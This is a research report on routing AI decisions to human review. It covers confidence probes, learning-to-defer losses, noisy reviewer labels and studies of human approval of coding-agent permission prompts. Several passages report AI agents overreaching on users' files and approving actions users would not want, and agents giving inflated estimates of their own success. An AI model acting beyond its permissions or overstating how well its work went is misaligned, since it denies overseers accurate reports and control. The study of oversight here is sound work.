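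Combining the probe with one that read a second model's activity raised the AUROC to 0.81–0.93 on familiar questions and 0.79–0.88 on unfamiliar ones. In one comparison, a probe on the second model alone did about as well as or better than a probe on the model that produced the answer. A company that buys a closed commercial system could therefore run the system's answers through an open model and put the probe on that model.

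Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, uses a small trained classifier to decide when a customer needs a person. The only account of it is the vendor's own, *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025). The classifier reads the conversation along with rules set by each business, such as handing over anyone who is angry about a bill. It then chooses whether to escalate, offer to escalate or let Fin answer, and cites the rule that applied. Intercom first used a large language model, then trained the smaller one on 4 million examples. The small model now handles about 90% of cases, and a large language model takes the rest, which are mostly very long or complex. According to Intercom, the small model is more than 98% accurate on the cases it handles, and the change cut half a second from each decision and about 3% from the cost of resolving a query.

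Intercom gives no miss rate for its classifier, and high accuracy doesn't imply a low one. If only 2% of conversations needed a person, a classifier that never escalated would be 98% accurate and miss every one of them. Intercom's classifier also has a different target from the insurer's router. It escalates for reasons such as anger, a direct request or a matching rule, so a customer who politely accepts a wrong answer may never reach a person.

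### Language models that read the whole case

The insurer could instead give a language model the complete file and the proposed decision, and ask for the probability that the decision is wrong. The model can detect problems that no numerical signal captures, such as a plumber's bill that contradicts the stated reason for refusing a claim. But it can also give a wrong decision a low probability of error because the decision looks reasonable.

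Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent wrote a fix. A second agent, built on the same model, read the task and the fix, explored the code and estimated the chance that the fix would succeed.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
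| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the fixes slightly better from the task and existing code alone than after seeing the fixes. The differences are too small to be sure of with 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the reader from how hard the task was.

They then told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a fix would work. In one task where the fix failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and estimated 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%. Across all three models, looking for bugs first cut the share of failed fixes rated 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, but roughly doubled the cost per review.

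For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by nearly the same amount. A standard recalibration formula improved calibration more, cutting the average gap between estimates and results from 42 points to 1 without a second prompt. But it left the AUROC at 0.58, so the estimates were no better at showing which fixes a person should check. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction to look for bugs seemed to improve the ranking as well, although those gains could also be chance.

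### Agents that decide for themselves when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models can combine an estimate of how likely an error is with how serious it would be. They gave eight models from four families cases drawn from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The researchers used a fifth data set, of moral dilemmas, as a side check. Most prompts included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

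From these choices, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen3.5 family, the large model had the higher threshold, at 81% compared with 56% for the small one. The thresholds for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were over 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate most cases even if the signal indicated 100% accuracy. When an error costs four times as much as escalating, the ideal threshold is 75%, so an insurer that swapped one of these models for another could go from far too few escalations to far too many.

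The researchers next removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some groups of loans and up to 27 points too high on some groups of comments.

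Telling a model about costs helped much more when it also reasoned at length. The table shows how often two models' choices matched the cost rule when an error cost four times as much as escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

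Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The model then made the recommended choice in every test except one borderline case, even on the film data, which it had not trained on. Without the accuracy signal, its score fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan data. At a cost ratio of 4, where the choice depends most on the exact accuracy, it scored between 48% and 68%. The model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it.

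The model had learned to apply the cost rule but not to recognise its own mistakes. The test counted a choice as correct if it followed from the stated accuracy, whether or not the prediction in that case was right. An insurer that trained an agent this way would still have to supply an error rate for every kind of claim, and with those rates, a line of ordinary code could apply the rule. A group rate also gives every claim in the group the same estimate, so it can't identify which ones the agent is likely to get wrong.

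An agent on a long task could update its estimate of success as it works. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for an estimate a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each programming task. The average fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop is not good evidence that the agents were noticing trouble. Only Gemini's estimates became better at distinguishing successes from failures, with the AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

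Instead of asking the agent, Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes learning from labelled examples how signals during the work relate to success. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 2. If it then produces a signal that is twice as common in failures as in successes, the odds halve to 3 to 4 and the chance drops to 43%. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below:

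*q* − *γ*/*L*

Here *q* is the chance that the helper is right, *γ* is the cost of handing over, and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. If the helper is right 90% of the time and a handover costs 15% as much as an error, the threshold is 75%. At earlier steps, the best threshold also depends on the cost of continuing and the value of waiting for more evidence. The organisation can change the costs without retraining because the learned estimate doesn't include them.

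Shaikh's method hands work to a stronger model, not a person. In a first test with a small and a larger coding model, handing over partway through an answer did better than checking finished answers at the same cost. The method assumes that each signal adds independent evidence, but signals from neighbouring words often overlap, and counting them separately makes the estimate overconfident.

### Confident errors

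Most of these signals work best when the model's uncertainty can be measured. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) explains why some errors show no sign of uncertainty. If a model lacks knowledge, its answers tend to vary, but if it has learned something false, it will usually repeat it with low uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) adds that models can make high-certainty errors even on questions they know the answer to, and that some of these errors recur in different settings.

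Shaikh simulated the effect on an agent that hands over difficult work. When 30% of the cases it would fail produced the same signals as successes, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%, so a manager who watched only the escalation rate might have thought the system was improving.

The table shows real scores from Sánchez's test, with answers grouped by stated confidence, for two models that searched the full folder of documents. It excludes four wrong answers from Fable 5 that had no usable confidence figure.

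| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: wrong | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 60–79 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 80–89 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| 90–100 | 118 | 22 | 81 | 9 |
| Total | 123 | 26 | 118 | 23 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally accurate. If a router sent every answer with stated confidence below 90 to review, reviewers would check 37 answers from Fable 5 and catch 14 of its 23 errors. They would check only 5 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and catch 4 of its 26 errors. Its other 22 errors had stated confidence of 90 or above, as did 96 correct answers, and the average confidence in that band was 98.4. Sánchez, of Toryx, found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had stated confidence of 80 or more under the original grading, compared with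 about 50% under the provisional regrading. The exact counts are uncertain, but many confident errors remain under both gradings.

A router with a confidence threshold sends every case below the threshold to human review. To catch an error made with 99% confidence, it must also send every correct decision made with 99% confidence or less, which may be nearly all of them. Recalibration can change that 99% to 81%, but it makes the same change to every correct decision that scored 99%.

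Even with perfect calibration, a router that uses only the chance of error will send either all or none of the insurer's 3,000 claims like claim B to review, whatever the threshold, because each has the same 1% chance. Finding the 30 wrong decisions without reviewing all 3,000 requires a signal that differs among these claims, such as a second model's finding that the fire report contradicts the reason for the refusal.

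## Learning when to defer to a human expert

A review improves a decision only if the reviewer is more likely than the system to be right. Suppose the insurer can send only one of two claims to a handler. The first is a dispute over a damaged carpet, and the photographs are so blurred that the system has a 55% chance of being right and the handler 58%. The second is a burst pipe, where the system has an 85% chance and the handler, who can phone the plumber, has 98%. A router that ranks claims by the system's uncertainty would send the carpet claim, which raises the chance of a correct decision by 3 percentage points, when sending the pipe claim would raise it by 13.

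Learning to defer trains a model to make this comparison. Each training record contains a past case, the right answer and the answer that a human expert gave. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of the whole system as:

*L* = average of (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

For each case, *d* is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the machine decides, *a* is 1 if the machine's answer is wrong, and *b* is 1 if the expert's answer is wrong. Every wrong answer therefore costs 1, whoever gives it. The ideal rule is to defer when:

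P(expert is right) ≥ the model's highest class probability

These are true probabilities given everything the model can observe about the case. The expert may know more. For example, a handler can phone the plumber. The model therefore has to use past cases to learn where that extra knowledge helps. If a review also counts as 0.05 errors, the expert's chance of being right must be at least 5 percentage points higher than the machine's to justify deferring.

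### An extra class for deferring

Training can't easily minimise this loss directly, because a small change in a model's scores usually leaves every decision the same and so gives no direction for improvement. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a surrogate, a smooth loss that training can reduce step by step. They also give the model one more possible output. A claims model that chooses between "pay" and "refuse" gets a third option, "defer". The model converts the three scores into probabilities in the usual way, and the system takes the option with the highest score. The surrogate loss for one record is:

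−log *p*(right answer) − *e* × log *p*(defer)

Here *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer. The second term, which applies only to cases that the expert got right, falls as the model gives more probability to deferring.

In one example, the insurer should pay a claim, but the model scores pay at 1.0, refuse at 2.0 and defer at 1.5, so it would refuse the claim. The probabilities are 18.6%, 50.6% and 30.7%, so the first term of the loss is 1.68. If the handler was right to pay, the second term adds 1.18, for a total of 2.86. The table shows how one training step would change the scores if it moved each by half the slope of the loss.

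| | Pay | Refuse | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before the step | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| After the step, if the handler was right | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.69 |
| After the step, if the handler was wrong | 1.41 | 1.75 | 1.35 |

If the handler was right, "defer" now has the highest score. If the handler was wrong too, "defer" drops to the lowest score and the model moves closer to paying the claim by itself.

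Over many similar claims, these steps balance out. Suppose refusing is right for 70% of them, paying is right for 30%, and the handler is right on 90%. The loss is lowest when the three outputs are in the ratio 70 to 30 to 90, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" then has the highest output, as the ideal rule requires, because the handler is right more often than refusing would be.

To get the handler's accuracy from the 47% output for "defer", the insurer has to divide 0.47 by 0.53, which gives about 0.9. But a trained network can also give "defer" an output of 60%, which would imply an accuracy of 150%. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed that this loss can produce miscalibrated estimates of the expert's accuracy, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024).

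The method also needs correct answers that don't come from the expert. If the insurer treats the handler's decision as the truth, the handler is right in every record by definition, and the ideal rule is to defer every claim to the handler. The insurer could instead use a second handler's independent assessment or the result of an appeal.

### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, minimising it leads to the same decisions as the ideal rule. Some plausible losses don't have this property. Mozannar and Sontag tried an earlier loss, adapted from the work of Madras's group, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the model learned never to defer. Its own training loss kept falling towards zero while the penalty for using the expert stayed constant,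 so training always favoured the model.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a router that chooses a reviewer and decides whether to buy that reviewer an extra report. Reviewer 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without the report and 0.90 with it, while reviewer 2 has an expected cost of 0.20 either way, so the best choice is reviewer 1 without the report. One natural design multiplies a loss for the choice of reviewer by a loss for the choice of report. In one version, this is equivalent to scoring each reviewer by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for reviewer 1 and 0.40 for reviewer 2. The router picks reviewer 2, which has the lower score, and more data would not correct the mistake, because reviewer 1's score includes the high cost with the report even though the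 best choice leaves the report out.

A consistent loss can still train a poor router, because real models can represent only some functions and training data is limited. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), who study deferral to several experts, therefore also look for a stronger guarantee, that minimising the surrogate finds a model with zero system loss whenever the chosen family contains one. Mozannar and others later showed that the 2020 loss lacks this guarantee, and Mao and colleagues construct losses that have it. But an insurer's model family is unlikely to contain such a model, and Montreuil and colleagues note that models trained with consistent losses can still underfit, or fail to learn patterns in the data.

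### Training around a fixed model

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the router together, so the classifier can specialise in the cases that the router doesn't send to the expert. For example, suppose a simple model can fit only one of two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and may fit neither. With joint training, the router can send the larger group to the expert while the classifier learns the smaller one.

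In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training was 6.4 points more accurate than training a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then comparing their confidence. The gain appeared only after the researchers changed the loss so that the classifier ignored every case the expert got right. With the standard loss, joint training was no more accurate than the separate models. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, however, joint training with the standard loss beat the separate models by about 1 point on average. It led by nearly 8 points with only 2,000 training images, which Mozannar and Sontag attribute to the separate method having to train two networks instead of one.

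An insurer that rents a hosted language model usually can't retrain it in this way. It can instead use two-stage training, which keeps the decision system fixed and trains only the router. For each past claim, the insurer records whether the system and the handler were each right, and the router learns from these records which to choose. Mao and colleagues treat the fixed model as one more expert the router can choose, with its own penalty for each case.

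Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, study how much accuracy two-stage training loses compared with joint training. The loss depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. For well-chosen families, the worst-case gap in error rate is at most the router's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. If these are 10 and 1,000, two-stage training causes at most one extra error per 100 cases. It should therefore lose little accuracy when a small router is attached to a very large model. However, the proof covers only problems with two possible answers, and it assumes that the first stage found the most accurate classifier in its family for the task. A general-purpose language model has not been trained that way on the insurer's claims.

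If the company does train its own classifier, two-stage training also makes better use of the data, because the first stage can learn from every claim with a known right answer, even those with no handler's answer. Alves and colleagues also object that joint training makes the classifier weakest on the cases it is likely to hand over. When a storm leaves the handlers with no time, the system has to decide those cases itself.

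### Teams of reviewers and fraud alerts

If one handler is better than everyone else on every claim, the ideal rule sends that person all the claims that need a human. Alves and colleagues avoid this in two steps. First, one model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. The analyst's identity is an input, so the model can learn from records in which only one analyst saw each case. A solver then assigns cases in batches, maximising the expected number of right decisions while giving each analyst a set number of cases. A manager can change those numbers every day without retraining the model.

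The researchers tested this on a public set of one million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and the system divided them about equally among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts when the first model flagged 5% of legitimate applications. A missed fraud costs 1 in every row, but the team of analysts and the cost of refusing a legitimate applicant vary from row to row, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

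| Cost of a missed fraud relative to a wrong refusal | Random assignment | One model per analyst | One shared model with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 12.2 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 17.5 times | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 88 times | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% across six scenarios. But in the scenario where missed frauds matter most, the shared model did no better than assigning alerts at random.

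They also warn that such a system may give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make that analyst's error rate look worse than a colleague's. They suggest occasionally assigning each analyst cases at random, which allows a fair comparison and supplies new training data.

A related router allocates human effort in training language models. Developers collect judgments of which of two answers is better, either from people or, more cheaply, from another model. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Lester James Miranda and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict how well a reward model, which scores answers, would perform after learning from a given mix of human and AI judgments. Their router then chooses the mix with the best predicted result. Requests that benefited from human judgment included those that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Because the router selects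 human judgments for their predicted benefit to training, it may send a person an example that the AI would also have judged correctly.

### When the expert's record is short or out of date

Organisations often know the right answer for many more cases than an expert has judged. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this with 50,000 photographs that had no human answers and 5,000 that did. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when a person would make a mistake, then used its predictions in place of the missing human answers in the larger set. A deferral system trained on both sets was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a system that compared separately trained confidence scores and 95.2% for people alone. The more accurate system needed more than twice as much human work, sending 48% of photographs to a person compared with 21% for the other system.

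A newly hired handler has no long record to learn from. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains one network to summarise a few of a person's past decisions and another to predict whether that person will be right on a new case. In the paper's hardest test on CIFAR-10, the system had 20 labelled decisions per expert. As the number of labels grew, its performance quickly approached that of a system trained on every expert's complete answers. But these experts were simulated, and each was always right on eight categories of photograph and always wrong on the other two. A system can learn much more from twenty decisions by such an expert than from twenty by a handler whose mistakes follow no simple pattern.

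Even a well-documented expert's accuracy can change during a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They give the router a record of whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases. In tests on photographs, this raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. With the annotators' recorded answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the smallest could have been due to chance.

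Most of the improvement came from learning when each annotator usually got worse. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an annotator departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives it only for the cases it defers. A router that stops sending work to a tired handler may therefore not detect when the handler has recovered.

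In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) address this with a method that sometimes chooses an action at random. Experts can come and go, and the system learns only whether the action it chose was correct. Under certain assumptions, the method's total excess loss over the best fixed rule grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. With a thousand times as many cases, the limit on total excess loss is a hundred times as high, so the limit per case is a tenth as high. The insurer could not use the method unchanged, because some of the random actions are decisions rather than handovers, and a customer should not lose emergency housing because of a random choice. The method also assumes that the system finds out whether its own decisions were right, but the insurer usually doesn't find this out when it sends a letter without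 review.

### Forty errors among two thousand

The ideal rule minimises the number of errors, which can be the wrong goal. For example, the insurer's system has a 99% chance of being right on each of the 3,000 refusals like claim B. Handlers who correct 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 3% of correct ones would be right on only 96.8% of these refusals, so the ideal rule sends none of them to review.

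The rule is correct by its own measure, because review would raise the number of wrong decisions from 30 to about 95. Of those, 6 would be errors that the handlers failed to correct and 89 would be errors that they introduced. Given enough data, a router trained with a consistent loss would leave all 30 wrong refusals unreviewed.

As with fraud on Pix, review can still reduce the total harm. Correcting 24 wrong refusals, each worth $50,000, saves $1.2 million. If the insurer pays $5,000 it didn't owe for each of the 89 new errors, those errors cost $445,000. The 3,000 reviews, at $20 each, cost another $60,000. Reviewing all the claims therefore leaves the insurer and its customers about $695,000 better off.

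The same problem affects the month as a whole. A loss that counts errors equally is lower for a router that catches 41 more ordinary errors than for one that catches all 40 high-impact errors. Yet those 40 errors cause 84% of the month's harm, at $50,000 each compared with $200 for an ordinary error.

Counting all errors equally can also hide harm to a particular group. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on detecting offensive tweets and measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. This gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert. When a router chose between them by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 45 points, even though the combined system was about as accurate as the alternatives.

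Cost weighting corrects the goal. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss has a term for every option, weighted by how much that option saves compared with the most expensive one:

−Σ (*c*max − *c*ₖ) × log *p*(*k*)

Suppose the right decision on a fire claim is to pay, and a handler would have paid. Refusing costs $50,000, deferring costs $20 for the review, and paying costs nothing beyond what the insurer owes. The weights are 50,000 for "pay", 49,980 for "defer" and 0 for "refuse". For a claim with $200 at stake, the weights are 200, 180 and 0. The fire claim therefore has about 250 times as much influence on training as the smaller claim. This version of the loss is consistent too.

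However, weighting does not add examples. Even if the insurer knew about all 2,000 errors, giving 40 of them a weight of 250 would make the set about as informative as 57 equally weighted errors. (The usual formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.) Forty examples may be enough for a model to learn that refusals of emergency housing deserve review, but it is much less likely to learn from them which 30 of 3,000 such refusals are wrong, particularly if the mistakes have different causes. A flexible model can also memorise the 40 cases. Its loss on them is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 250 has little effect.

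The system probably failed in the fraud experiment because the analysts rarely missed a fraud. When a missed fraud counted 88 times as much as a wrong refusal, the simulated analysts missed one in only 0.3% of their decisions, or about 9 of the roughly 2,900 past decisions available for each analyst. Those mistakes still made up nearly half of the analysts' total weighted error. The model's estimates of who would be right had an AUROC below 0.5, so they ranked the analysts' decisions no better than a coin flip would. The estimates were also this weak when the first model raised more alerts, but in that case the system still beat random assignment, perhaps because it chose well which cases to leave to the classifier, whose accuracy it could still estimate.

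Standard remedies for rare classes don't suit deferral well. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) calls them "even more problematic" here because they would add costs to experts when the loss already assigns each expert a cost for each case. Weights can also distort a router's probabilities. If the insurer weights wrong decisions 250 times as heavily as correct ones, a well-trained model will estimate a 72% chance of error for a claim whose true chance is 1%. Multiplying that 72% by the money at stake would count the stakes twice.

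The insurer could instead train an unweighted model to predict errors and multiply its probabilities by a harm estimate from the case file. The model would then also learn from the 1,960 ordinary errors. This helps to the extent that high-impact errors have the same causes as ordinary ones, such as a misread plumber's bill. It won't help when the system misreads a policy clause that applies only after a fire, because the ordinary errors include no examples of that mistake.

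## Training on the records of past reviews

The insurer can train its router only on what it has recorded. Its log contains five kinds of oversight outcome, and each is indirect evidence of whether a decision was wrong.

| Record | What happened | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A reviewer let the decision stand | The reviewer was in a hurry, or the file didn't show the problem |
| Rejection | A reviewer stopped the decision | The claim was a duplicate, or the customer had withdrawn it |
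| Correction | A reviewer replaced the decision | The original was acceptable, or the replacement was worse |
| Appeal | The customer objected | The decision was right but unwelcome |
| Incident | Someone traced a later harm to the decision | The decision was sound and the harm was bad luck |

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation explain who chose the labels and how they generated them. The documentation should also identify labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depend on an individual's discretion. Every approval, rejection and correction in the insurer's log depends on a reviewer's discretion, so each needs a warning by that standard.

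Suppose, as before, that reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 3% of the correct ones. On average, the month's 5,000 reviews then produce these labels:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer changes the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 360 | 1,440 | 1,800 |
| Correct decisions | 3,104 | 96 | 3,200 |
| All reviewed decisions | 3,464 | 1,536 | 5,000 |

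About one in ten of the decisions that reviewers approve is wrong. If reviewers catch high-impact errors at the same rate as other errors, they approve two of the ten that reach them, and a model trained on the log would treat both as examples of good decisions.

### Objections and harm

The easiest model to train on this log of past reviews predicts whether a reviewer would object. But reviewers can object to harmless decisions and approve harmful ones. The log also counts adding $15 to a payment and reversing a refusal of emergency housing as one correction each, and small corrections are far more common. If reviewers routinely overlook a clause that applies after a fire, even a model that predicts their objections perfectly will give low scores to claims in which the system misread that clause.

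Predicting objections can still be useful, because a review that ends in approval changes nothing. But a low predicted chance of objection can mean either that the decision is probably right or that reviewers can't tell it is wrong. In the second case, the insurer should train its reviewers or give them more time, but it won't learn this from a log of objections. To predict harm, the insurer needs a log with separate fields for whether the decision was wrong, how much harm it could have done, and how somebody established this.

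### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people notice a dangerous action among many routine ones. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, the approval gate in Claude Code, on the same commands.

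The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from those figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
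| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They stopped only 6, so some commands were probably hard for both to judge.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same. An approval late in a long session is therefore weaker evidence that a command is safe than an early one. Turan assumed a similar decline when simulating a tired reviewer.

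At the testers' overall rate, people reviewing 1,000 dangerous actions would stop 136 and approve 864. If a company used these approvals as training labels, all 864 dangerous actions would be labeled safe. At the testers' rate after 50 prompts, 950 would be labeled safe.

The same labels would also distort any test of a new router. If the testers' answers were treated as correct, 800 of auto mode's 937 blocks would count as false alarms. A classifier that was right to block all 937 commands would therefore appear to be wrong on 85% of them, and tuning it to agree with the testers would make it worse.

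How much a model could still learn from such labels depends on which dangerous actions people miss. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If they rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, a dangerous command would be about 4.5 times as likely to be rejected as a typical one. With enough data, a model could learn to rank dangerous commands above routine ones. But it would estimate only about a 14% chance of rejection for them, so a system that flagged only commands with an estimate above 50% would miss them all. And if people always approve a particular kind of dangerous command, the model will learn to treat that kind as safe.

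The study has several limits. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so part of the fall over a session could reflect differences between the people who saw it early and those who saw it late. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. It gives no false alarm rate for auto mode on the harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

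Other evidence suggests that people approve many actions they would not want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which users wrote their own permission rules. Agents carried out 148 actions that overreached. Users had approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

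One click can also approve many actions, because some coding tools let a user permit a type of action for a whole session or longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that even repeated individual approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A log should at least distinguish actions that a person approved individually from those allowed by an earlier permission.

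The form of the request also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely express a preference for another approach, but users who reject plans that often are probably reading them. Users can also object by interrupting the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. A log that leaves out interruptions will therefore miss many of their objections.

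### Reviewers who trust the answer

A reviewer can also take time over a case and still approve a wrong decision. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model was right on three of the four questions. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time.

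Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Participants who also received a list of research questions from the model were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers also averaged 73%.

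Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that the participants knew little about, and the models date from 2023. A claims handler knows insurance far better than these participants knew Lojban. Still, the second experiment gives the insurer a reason not to assume that 20 minutes spent on a file means the handler's approval is reliable.

The way a company collects labels can also change them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to each check ten figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who did not have to. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

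A correction is more informative than a rejection because it includes the right decision. But if handlers must fill in a long form for each correction, they may approve more errors, and the router will learn from those approvals. The insurer could let handlers object with one click and ask a colleague to complete the correction.

The insurer could also check the log for signs of fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes tracking how reviewers' acceptance rates change as they tire. If a handler approves 60% of claims in the morning and 90% of similar claims in the late afternoon, the insurer can give the later approvals less weight in training. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the AI's output goes through. An approval from a handler with a target for closed claims is weaker evidence because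 approving helps the handler meet the target.

### What a rejection is worth

Rejections are also a noisy signal. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests, or proposed code changes, that coding agents submitted to popular open-source projects. Of 9,799 that people had reviewed, the projects merged 6,179 and rejected 3,620. The researchers then read a sample of 717, along with the comments, test results and later edits.

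| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an inactive request | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |
| All rejections in the sample | 353 | 100% |

Agent failures account for between 35.7% and 68.8% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were failures. Even at the upper end, a router can learn nothing about code quality from nearly a third of the rejections.

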